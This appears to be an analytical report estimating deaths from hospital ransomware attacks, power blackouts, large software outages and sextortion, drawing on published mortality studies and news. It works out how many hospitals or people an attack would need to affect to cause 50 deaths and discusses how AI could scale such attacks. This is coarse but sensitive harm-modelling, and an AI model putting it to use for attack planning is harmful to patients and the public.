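The number of patients at a hospital fell by 17 to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. The drop makes death rates hard to compare. The death rate may fall even though care has got worse if ambulances take the sickest patients elsewhere, or rise even though care is as good as before if healthier patients stay away. The main analysis therefore follows only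 patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began.

People still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have gone home, so their death rates can't be compared directly to find the effect of an attack. Neprash and colleagues therefore measured the usual gap in death rates at similar hospitals that were not attacked, where patients in hospital on the date of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die before discharge than patients from the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 4.0 points. The difference between the two gaps, 1.2 points, is a first estimate of the attack's effect on mortality. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics changes the estimate only slightly, to 1.27 points.

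The comparison hospitals were in the same state but in a different referral area, so they were unlikely to receive the diverted patients. A second analysis used a different comparison group, hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and the estimate was 1.40 points.

About 3.7 of every 100 patients in the study died in hospital. Among patients who were in hospital when an attack began, there were an estimated 1.27 or 1.40 extra deaths per 100, depending on the comparison group. That raises the death rate to about 5.0 per 100, the published increase of 34 to 38%, and amounts to one extra death for every 71 to 79 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.27 estimate is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100.

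The relative increase in deaths depends on the baseline. Most of the patients behind the 3.7% figure had left hospital before the attack. Those still there were sicker, and judging from the gap at the comparison hospitals, about 6% of them would have died without any attack. Against that 6%, 1.27 percentage points is an increase of only about a fifth. The number of extra deaths per 100 patients is the same with either baseline, so it is better for estimating death tolls.

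The paper's estimate, as reported by Straw and colleagues, is 69 to 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing those deaths by the added risk implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when the attacks began. The paper's appendix lists 148 attacked hospitals, so there was roughly one extra death for every two hospitals. The estimate in an earlier version was 42 to 67 deaths, according to Paubox, an email security company. These totals leave out younger patients with private insurance, and apparently anyone who arrived after the attack began, so the full number is probably higher.

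### How firm the estimate is

The working paper covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals and gave two main estimates of the rise in deaths. Compared with all general hospitals in the same state outside the referral area, the rise was 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, it was 1.2 percentage points, or 36%.

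The published version uses a narrower same-state group of 873 hospitals that looked more like the attacked ones. This was reasonable because attacked hospitals took in an average of $361 million a year, against $222 million elsewhere, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, and they also had higher death rates to begin with. The estimate rose from 0.77 points to 1.27 in the published version. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, and the two confidence intervals overlap, but the result clearly depends to some extent on which hospitals are used for comparison.

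Other checks support the finding. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the published estimates only to 1.15 and 1.26 points. In the working paper, the effect was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. We would expect this if the disruption was causing the deaths. The effect was larger still for Black patients, at about 2.2 points.

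McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, which makes the rise in hospital deaths harder to interpret. Perhaps some dying patients who would normally have gone home or to a hospice stayed on the ward because staff could not arrange their discharge. Or the attacks may have brought forward deaths that were only days or weeks away. In either case, the rise in hospital deaths would exaggerate the loss of life. But the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to show whether it does. The estimated rise was 0.17 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 1.2, which is compatible both with no extra deaths and with the full 0.77-point rise seen in hospital deaths.

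### The hospitals next door

When a hospital turns patients away, nearby hospitals have to treat them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments in San Diego during an attack on a nearby health system in May 2021. The attack disrupted four hospitals, with more than 1,300 beds between them, for four weeks. Compared with the previous four weeks, daily visits to the two departments rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The number of patients who left before a clinician saw them more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the typical wait for a brain scan did not increase (18 minutes, compared with 19 before).

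Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths. They also had no comparison group, so they could not separate the attack's effects from those of anything else that changed that month, such as a wave of infections. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) partly addresses this problem. It covers eight attacks on 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020 and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024), compares 17 hospitals close to the attacked ones with 20 farther away.

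HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024) reports that Abouk and Powell found emergency visits to attacked hospitals fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, while visits to nearby hospitals rose by up to 7%. Their use of a comparison group strengthens the evidence that attacks send patients to nearby hospitals, but they did not track what happened to those patients.

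Both versions of the Minnesota study looked for a rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, and neither found one. In the published version, the estimated effect on patients already in hospitals in the same referral area was 0.13 points, and the data make an effect much above 0.4 unlikely. For the average patient already admitted, crowding at a neighbouring hospital therefore seems much less dangerous than being in the hospital under attack.

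Diversions are most dangerous for patients who have not yet reached hospital. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who arrived at hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so the numbers were probably small, and two or three different outcomes could change the rate considerably. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among new patients at neighbouring hospitals, but cardiac arrests are too rare to affect the overall death rate of those patients much.

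### WannaCry and data breaches

A ransomware attack can reach many hospitals without causing a detectable rise in recorded deaths. In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths. However, the attack lasted less than 24 hours, and the study covered only deaths in emergency departments, so it would have missed deaths on wards.

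*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that being affected by WannaCry was associated with a hospital mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. The attack probably did not cause this difference. If an average hospital scores 100, as is usual for such indices, deaths during the week of the attack would have had to more than quadruple to raise the whole year's figure by 7%, and an increase that large would have been noticed. Hospitals with outdated computers probably had other problems too, which could explain the higher mortality.

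*Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) examined a slower kind of harm. It followed 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016 and compared changes in heart attack deaths at hospitals that had suffered a data breach with changes at the others. After a breach, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, or 23 to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, according to HIPAA Journal. The researchers suspected that the security measures hospitals added after a breach were responsible. These measures may slow staff in delivering urgent care, according to Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019).

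If they are right, an attack could keep causing deaths long after the computers are working again. But McGlave and colleagues point out that a breach in these data can be a misplaced laptop or an employee opening the wrong file. The finding is therefore weak evidence about ransomware. The study design also leaves the cause uncertain, because worsening management at a hospital might have led to both a breach and poorer care.

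### Three deaths linked to attacks

In September 2020, ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn ambulances away, and a woman died after her ambulance took her to a hospital in another city. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but concluded two months later that she was so ill she would probably have died anyway. People still often describe hers as the first death from ransomware. SecureWorld (2024), for example, mentions her death but not the prosecutors' conclusion.

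In July 2019, a baby girl was born at Springhill Memorial Hospital in Alabama while ransomware had disabled the hospital's systems. The umbilical cord was around her neck, and she died nine months later of a brain injury. According to her mother's lawsuit, staff missed the danger because they could not see the fetal heart readings that normally appear on a large screen at the nurses' station. SecureWorld reports that the attending doctor texted that she would have performed a caesarean section if she had seen the readings. The hospital denied responsibility, and the two sides settled, so no court ruled on the cause.

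The third case followed an attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. Straw and colleagues mention reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. The hospital trust said in 2025 that several factors had contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This case is the best supported of the three because the hospital's own investigators linked the death to the attack. They did not say that the attack was the only cause or that the patient would otherwise have lived.

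Researchers can be fairly confident that attacks caused 70 deaths without being able to identify any one of them. Suppose 1,000 patients like those in the Minnesota study are in hospital when an attack begins. Based on the study's average, about 37 would have died without the attack, but about 50 die. A doctor reading the 50 files would find mostly old and very ill people, and nearly every death would look plausible without an attack. The attack caused about 13 of the 50 deaths, so there is roughly a 25% chance that it caused a death picked at random. With the higher baseline of 6%, the chance is about 17%.

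Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused a death. Statistics alone can meet that test only if an attack at least doubles the death rate. Even the largest rise in the working paper, 73% for Black patients, implies a 42% probability that the attack caused a given death. To get past 50%, a family needs evidence about the particular patient, such as a heart trace that nobody saw. Such evidence is why the Springhill lawsuit could make a serious case about one baby, when most of the patients in the statistics would have had no case.

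### How many patients it would take to cause 50 deaths

Seventy deaths exceed the mass-casualty threshold of 50, but they came from dozens of separate attacks over six years. For a single attack to cause 50 extra deaths among patients already in hospital, the number of patients has to be 50 divided by the added risk for each:

50 ÷ 0.0127 ≈ 3,900

This estimate assumes that every patient faces the same added risk as the Medicare patients in the study, that the risk does not grow when more hospitals fail at once, and that no one who arrives later or goes elsewhere dies because of the attack. The table shows the estimate at different levels of added risk.

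| Basis for the added risk | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Patients needed for 50 extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neprash and colleagues, similar hospitals | 1.27 | 3,900 |
| Neprash and colleagues, hospitals hit later | 1.40 | 3,600 |
| 95% interval around the 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 12,300 to 2,300 |
| McGlave and colleagues, most severe attacks | 1.28 to 1.87 | 3,900 to 2,700 |
| Half of 1.27, to allow for younger patients | 0.635 | 7,900 |

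The San Diego attack hit about 1,300 of the 3,900 beds, or a third. The largest attack in the working paper hit 22 hospitals. If each had 150 patients and the attack raised their risk of death by an average of 0.635 percentage points, we would expect about 21 extra deaths. At that rate, an attack would have to hit about 53 hospitals to cause 50 extra deaths. Dameff and colleagues mention a September 2020 attack that affected more than 200 facilities, but most of these cannot have been general hospitals, since no attack in the working paper hit more than 22.

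Counting patients admitted during the first week of an attack lowers the requirement from 3,900 to about 2,900. McGlave and colleagues estimated that these patients had a smaller added risk of death, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, though they were less confident in this figure because the mix of patients had changed. If the average stay is five days and admissions fall by a fifth, a hospital admits about 1.1 patients that week for every patient already there when the attack began.

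The assumption most likely to fail is that the risk per patient stays the same. In these studies, neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the patients who were turned away, which they could not do if they were under attack too. The data include no attack on every hospital in a large city, and the deaths per 100 patients in such an attack could be much higher. In 2021, 70% of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers hit several facilities at once, up from 18% in 2016, according to Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*. Attackers can also disrupt many hospitals with one intrusion by targeting a supplier like Synnovis or the radiotherapy company.

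Serious injuries also count toward the threshold, but none of these calculations include them. The total of 170 incidents after the Synnovis attack does not separate serious injuries from minor ones, so it does not show whether the attack passed the threshold of 50.

### Whether AI contributed

None of these studies isolates AI's contribution to the deaths. The main ones use hospital data that end in 2021 or earlier, before attackers had anything like today's language models, and Medicare claims don't record how an intruder got into the network. The 69 to 76 deaths are therefore an estimate of the harm criminals could do largely without AI. The Synnovis attack came later, but there is no public evidence that AI contributed to it.

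We have no comparison of attacks made with and without AI, so we can only describe how AI would have to change attacks to cause more deaths. If AI doubled the number of attacks and they were otherwise the same, deaths among Medicare patients would rise from about one a month to about two, but no single event would be much deadlier than before. To cause 50 deaths in a single event, AI would have to help attackers disable several dozen hospitals at the same time, or keep a smaller number offline for much longer than they can now.

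## Deaths in blackouts and other large outages

Storms, cold spells and engineering faults have cut off electricity for long enough to kill many people, but no known cyberattack has. An oxygen machine stops when the power fails, whatever the cause, so these outages are good evidence of what would follow a successful attack on a grid. None of the blackouts described here was deliberate or involved AI.

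A computer fault contributed to the 2003 blackout in North America. On 14 August, a control-room alarm failed at a power company in Ohio. Operators spent an hour and a half trying to understand what was happening while three power lines sagged into trees and switched off. The outage then spread through southeastern Canada and eight US states, and 50 million people lost power for up to two days, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008). An attacker who disabled the same alarm would have left the operators without the same warnings.

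### How people die without power

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri overwhelmed the Texas grid and millions of people lost power. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Most of these people, 161, died from exposure to cold, and 125 of those were 60 or older, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. Road accidents killed 22 people, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10 and falls nine. The road deaths had more to do with ice than with the loss of power, so not all 246 deaths can be attributed to the blackout.

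People can also die from heat when a building loses cooling. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a nursing home near Miami that lost its air conditioning after Hurricane Irma in 2017. The storm had not otherwise affected the building, but 12 residents died, many of them mainly from the heat.

Some people die from using generators, fuel-burning heaters or candles when the power is out. Generators and heaters give off carbon monoxide, which builds up indoors, and candles start fires. In Texas, more than 1,400 people needed treatment for carbon monoxide poisoning, according to *Mortality surveillance during Winter Storm Uri*. Officials linked eight deaths to a ten-hour power cut in Spain and Portugal, and four of them were from such poisonings and fires, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian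 Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

Medical devices without a spare battery fail within hours in a blackout. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of New York City households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and nearly 17% do in some neighbourhoods. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found that emergency calls for breathing and heart problems rose significantly during the blackout, and they linked the extra hospital visits to breathing devices that had stopped.

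The 2003 blackout stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in New York buildings of more than six floors, along with the lifts, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Someone with heart disease on the fifteenth floor then has to carry water up the stairs or go without. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists this kind of exertion, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies among the possible reasons that deaths from disease rose. In a longer outage, the telephones may fail too. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that 8.8% of households in the most remote parts of the island said they had been unable to reach the emergency number after the 2017 storm.

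### What the death counts miss

Most deaths caused by large outages look ordinary on a death certificate. If a man's heart fails while he is climbing a dark staircase because the lift has no power, his death is recorded as heart disease, and his doctor may never learn that the lift was out. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, and in every large outage they have studied closely, the estimate is well above the official count.

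Officials reported six deaths in New York City from the 2003 blackout, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90. They used data from 1987 to 2005 to model how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for the weather, the season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% interval 28 to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12 to 41%). Accidents are a small share of all deaths, so these percentages imply that only about a dozen of the 90 deaths were accidental. Death rates also stayed slightly high for the rest of August, when they should have dipped if the blackout had only killed people who were about to die anyway.

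In Texas the dispute has been more public. The state health department counted 246 deaths, including only those where a doctor, medical examiner or other certifier confirmed that the storm played a part (Texas DSHS, 2021). BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19 with the number expected from 2015 to 2019 data. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease jumped that week, as we would expect if the state had missed many deaths from heart attacks.

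Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who had advised BuzzFeed News, later estimated a higher toll of 814, but called the figure "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022). The health department replied that such figures are a statistical exercise, while its own is a count (HPPR, *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout*, 2022). That distinction is correct, but the count is only as complete as the death certificates it relies on. The statistical figure is more useful for estimating the toll of a future outage, even though it doesn't identify the individuals who died.

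Puerto Rico's first official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria was 64. The island's forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. In early 2018, Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households and asked who had died. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, each representing more than 300 across the island.

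Researchers at George Washington University, working for Puerto Rico's government, used death registrations and adjusted for people leaving the island. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a later review of all the estimates that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. The paper's own comparison found 1,650 more death certificates than in the same months a year earlier, but it didn't adjust for the many people who had moved away, which lowered the number of deaths to expect in Puerto Rico. The university's figure is the better guide to the size of the toll, but the survey is still valuable because the interviewers could ask how people had died.

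The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was much shorter, at about ten hours, and the weather was mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou predicted daily deaths from records going back to 2010, allowing for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (28 to 300), compared with the seven deaths officials had confirmed. Almost all the excess deaths came on the two days after the blackout. They report a 2.4% rise, but 167 deaths would be closer to 5% of the roughly 3,500 that Spain's monitoring system predicted for those three days. Portugal had no clear increase.

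*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had used that monitoring system to reach a similar estimate for Spain, 147 excess deaths, but with an interval from −35 to 330. The excess ranked twelfth when compared with 162 three-day periods from the same weeks of six years, so excesses of that size occur about 7% of the time anyway. The agreement between the two estimates adds little confidence because both describe the same deaths.

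Over the week after the blackout, the estimated excess in Spain falls to 72 deaths (interval −202 to 319). Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or ordinary variation in weekly deaths may hide the effect. Studies of hospital ransomware have the same problem with deaths within 30 days. For several days, the blackout also interrupted the electronic death notices that feed Spain's monitoring system, so an early count was impossible when it would have been most useful.

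### Separating lost power from the storm

New York and Spain had no storm, so their estimates come closest to the effect of losing power alone. The main argument for attributing the Texas deaths to the outages rather than the cold is a comparison with neighbouring states. Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma had the same bad weather but milder outages, and BuzzFeed News found no similar spike in deaths there. These five states have about 17 million people to Texas's 29 million, so the same excess death rate would have added about 400 deaths among them. That would have been harder to overlook than the roughly 100 extra deaths expected in Oklahoma alone, with its 4 million people, which a weekly model could miss. The outages therefore probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas, though poorly insulated homes may have made the cold more dangerous there even without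 outages.

In Puerto Rico, the causes of death are almost impossible to separate. By the end of 2017, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. Relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care and nearly one in ten directly to the hurricane, but Kishore and colleagues could not check these answers. Remote areas waited longest for power but did not have a clearly higher death rate. This is some evidence against power loss as the main cause, but with only 38 deaths, only a very strong pattern would be visible.

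Nursing homes allow a better comparison, because some lost power and others kept it during the same storm. Skarha and colleagues followed 54,095 residents of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. In the 299 homes that lost power, the odds of dying within seven days were 25% higher than in the 292 that did not (5 to 48%), and within 30 days they were 12% higher (2 to 23%). Residents who lost power were slightly older, but the seven-day increase was 18 to 25% in every age group, so age does not explain it. The storm could still explain part of the difference if it was stronger where it knocked out power. The records also don't show how long most homes were without power, so the 25% figure averages brief outages with ones that lasted days.

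*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water during the storm with 943 that reported no loss. Weekly death rates were falling in both groups as COVID-19 vaccines took effect, but they fell by 0.28 percentage points at the homes that reported no loss and by 0.15 points at the affected homes. The gap of 0.13 points (0.03 to 0.23) amounts to about 40 additional deaths among roughly 8,000 residents over four weeks. Slower vaccination at the affected homes could have produced the same pattern.

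Homes that lost both power and water did worse, by 0.60 points (0.04 to 1.16), while those that lost only power had no significant increase. But Downer and colleagues left out the week of the storm and the week after it, when deaths from cold were most likely. Their result therefore concerns delayed harm, such as infections that spread when staff cannot wash residents properly, and does not show that losing power alone was safe.

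### Duration, weather and age

We can compare these outages roughly by dividing the excess deaths by the number of people affected and the days they spent without power.

| Outage | Time without power | Weather | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Excess per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 1 day | Hot | 6 | About 90 | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average by December | Hurricane, then tropical | 64 at first | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | 11 |
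| Texas, 2021 | Hours to several days | Freezing | 246 | 702 (426 to 978) | At least 12 |
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | Mild | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) | 9 |

The rates are surprisingly close for outages that differ about two-hundredfold in length. Some of this is luck, since the interval for Spain alone runs from 1.5 to 16 deaths per million per day. Puerto Rico's rate is probably too high, because its death count includes people the hurricane killed directly and runs to February, while the count of days without power stops in December. The Texas rate assumes that all 29 million residents averaged two days without power. Many never lost power, so the rate among those who did was probably a good deal higher.

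Still, about ten deaths per million people per day is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, 50 excess deaths would require 5 million people to lose power for a day, or 500,000 people for ten days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours. If each customer was a household of two or three people, we would expect one or two deaths, and nobody would have noticed them among the ordinary deaths of a December week. The Kyiv attack a year later was smaller. We can therefore infer little from the absence of known deaths in these attacks about what a longer one would do.

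The causes of death change as an outage continues, which the simple rate doesn't show. In the first hours, the dangers are stopped breathing machines, dark stairs and fumes. After a few days, food and medicines spoil and unheated homes get colder. Cowan and colleagues found that after several months in Puerto Rico, there were more deaths than a year earlier from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Deaths from sepsis rose from 409 to 566.

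Weather during an outage can raise the death toll, regardless of how long the outage lasts. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather may explain why deaths rose less in Spain's blackout than in others. They cite an 11% rise in deaths over three days after a typhoon cut power around Tokyo in 2019. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of that outage, found that losing power had little effect on mortality and that heat was no more strongly linked to deaths where the outage was worse. Simulations of blackouts during heat waves, covered in the section on scenario models, give much higher death tolls than any in the table.

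Older people account for most of the deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that 98 of the 167 deaths in Spain were among women aged 85 or over, although García-García and colleagues found the largest increase at ages 65 to 84. Most people aged 85 or over are women, and people of that age are more likely to live in care homes or depend on visiting nurses. But in Puerto Rico, the over-65s' share of deaths rose only from 76.0% to 76.5%. An outage of several months seems to raise death rates at most ages, whereas a short one mainly harms people who were already frail.

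### Software failures in 2024 and 2026

Computers can fail in many countries at once even when the electricity stays on. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of Microsoft Windows machines but disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world, according to Business Standard.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to identify disruptions at 759 American hospitals, about 34 times as many as in the largest ransomware attack in McGlave and colleagues' study. Nearly 1,100 services failed, and 59% of them were either non-clinical or impossible to classify. The measurements cannot show whether any patient was harmed.

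If every one of those hospitals had become as dangerous as one under a ransomware attack, with 150 patients each and the lower added risk used earlier, we would expect about 720 extra deaths. The real figure was almost certainly far lower, because staff could repair a crashed computer by removing the faulty file and patients' records were intact, while ransomware can keep a hospital from its records for weeks. The outage shows that a failure at a single supplier can disrupt enough hospitals for a mass-casualty event, but whether patients die depends on how many systems each hospital loses and for how long.

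A cluster of failures in November 2026 raised suspicions of an attack. On 12 November, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services for about 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced it to a software defect introduced in July. About 14% of the relevant servers were already unavailable when traffic rose. As more servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, until over 80% had failed. Business Standard reports that staff in British hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to email and to systems for sharing patient information.

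The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. Old telecommunications equipment had become unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators were examining a site in Arkansas where a contractor had installed a new router. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that the fault affected 17 of the country's 22 major control centres, but that some radio and radar kept working and officials reported no threat to aircraft safety. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights. Controllers could keep people safe by grounding aircraft, but a hospital or a heating network cannot safely shut down in the same way.

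United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages within days. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack in any of them. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages unrelated and said there was "zero evidence" of hostile actors. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks disagreed, writing that the week's events were "not a coincidence" and that AI was making it easier to attack many customers. But his company sells protection against such attacks, and the technical findings for Microsoft and the FAA describe two different faults.

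AI may have contributed to the NSA's outage without any attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on updates that fixed a flaw discovered with AI. He said that organisations were hurrying to upgrade and that some systems were not coming back as expected. The FAA and Microsoft said AI had not caused their failures. Nobody appears to have measured any effect of the November outages on patients, and there are no reports of deaths.

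### What carries over to an attack

People would die in the same ways after an attack as in other outages, and the same people would be most at risk. The blackouts in New York and Spain are the closest comparisons, because the power failed without warning and the roads stayed open. Before a hurricane, by contrast, people can charge batteries, collect medicines and move frail relatives.

Puerto Rico's death toll is a worse guide to a cyberattack that cuts power for the same length of time, because it includes deaths that only the storm could cause. The hurricane blocked roads and brought down power lines across the entire island, which a digital attack would not do. Attackers would also have to keep the power off for months, and they have not yet managed more than a few hours. They would probably need to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers (discussed in a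 later section).

An attacker can make other conditions worse than an accident would. They can wait for the coldest night of the year, whereas a random fault is unlikely to happen then. Cutting power and water together may do more harm than cutting either alone, if Downer and colleagues' result holds more widely. Attackers can also obstruct repairs. The switches that Ukrainian engineers closed by hand in 2015 stayed closed, but intruders who still had access might undo each repair or disrupt the communications that crews rely on. Even a modest delay matters, because the number of deaths depends on how long people go without power as well as on how many lose it.

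If the December 2025 attack in Poland had cut power to almost 500,000 people, as a minister feared, the average rate implies that about five people would have died in the first day and 50 within ten days. Snow and freezing temperatures would probably have made the toll reach 50 sooner, perhaps within a few days if the homes had also lost heating.

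## Studies and cases of harassment, extortion and fraud that led to injury

A blackout or a ransomware attack can endanger thousands of people at once, but threats and frauds usually reach one victim at a time. They can lead to injury without any machine failing, because the harm depends on what a frightened or ashamed person does next, or on what armed police do when they believe a false report. The evidence that a digital act caused a particular death is sometimes better in these cases than in hospital attacks, because the messages survive and the death may follow within hours, although AI's role is usually less certain.

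### Sexual extortion

In financial sexual extortion, often called sextortion, criminals threaten to publish a victim's nude images unless the victim pays. They typically pose as a young woman on social media, persuade a teenage boy to send a picture and demand money at once. The victim believes he has only minutes to stop his life from being ruined.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026), which keeps the main American count, received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. It has documented at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have killed themselves since 2021 after such blackmail, according to AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies’ choices make abuse harder*. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI, 2026) reported that four state investigators were trying in June to identify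 and locate more than 150 child victims.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the trend. A law passed in 2024 required technology companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* acknowledges that this affected the category's growth. Encryption reduces the number of reports because companies cannot read encrypted messages. The count of suicides is a minimum because some families may never find the threats their child received. Elijah Heacock's parents learned why their son had died only when they found the threats on his phone.

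When the messages survive, investigators can be fairly confident about the cause. Gavin Guffey, a 17-year-old in South Carolina, died in July 2022 during an exchange with a blackmailer. The man accused of targeting him has since agreed to plead guilty to charges that include cyberstalking resulting in death, according to AP's *As sextortion cases surge, a family mourning their son*. In New Zealand, police called blackmail "the predominant contributing factor" in the 2023 suicide of an 18-year-old man with no known mental health problems, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Online blackmail warning after teen's death*.

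A 41-year-old man in Auckland died in 2024 within hours of his first contact with a blackmailer. The coroner had "no doubt" that the blackmailer's actions were the primary factor, according to Otago Daily Times' *Coroner*. But the man had also lost a relative, was struggling with a break-up and had money problems. The blackmail might not have led to his death without these other problems, which makes the danger to future victims harder to predict.

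Surveys suggest that the reports cover a small part of the problem, but their estimates differ widely. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey by a child-safety charity, found that 20% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had faced a threat to share a sexual image of them. A year later the charity asked almost the same question, and Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) put the figure at 6%. About 21 million Americans are that age, so the surveys imply either 4.2 million victims or 1.3 million. Thorn suggests that question order and respondents' ages may explain part of the gap. Both figures include threats from classmates and former partners, who often want more pictures or a resumed relationship rather than money.

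Of the 285 victims in the earlier survey, 15% said they had physically hurt themselves in response. The rate was 10% for boys and 11% for girls, so rates among the other 19 victims must have been much higher. Even 10% of the lower estimate would be about 130,000 teenagers, but victims were not asked how serious their injuries were, and the results depend on their own judgment of why they had hurt themselves.

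Some blackmailers intend to cause injury. In the same survey, 9% of victims said the person threatening them had demanded that they hurt themselves. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports about violent online groups or individuals who push children to harm themselves and others. That was more than double the 2024 figure, but better reporting by companies accounts for much of the rise.

### Faked images and invented people

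AI can let blackmailers threaten a victim without first obtaining a real nude image. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* reports that Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died in February 2025 after someone demanded $3,000 to suppress an AI-generated nude image of him. In LEX 18's *Glasgow parents sound alarm on sextortion after losing their 16-year-old son*, his family said he received 150 messages within 20 minutes. NewsNation reported that nobody knows whether he realised the image was fake. The threat may have worked even if he did, since a boy who knows a picture is fake can still expect his classmates to believe it.

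Blackmail with AI-generated nude images is the clearest case in which AI supplied the threat. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse images, has warned that blackmailers no longer need a real picture, according to NZ Herald's *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail*. They can now easily target a boy who has never sent anyone a nude photograph, which used to be hard.

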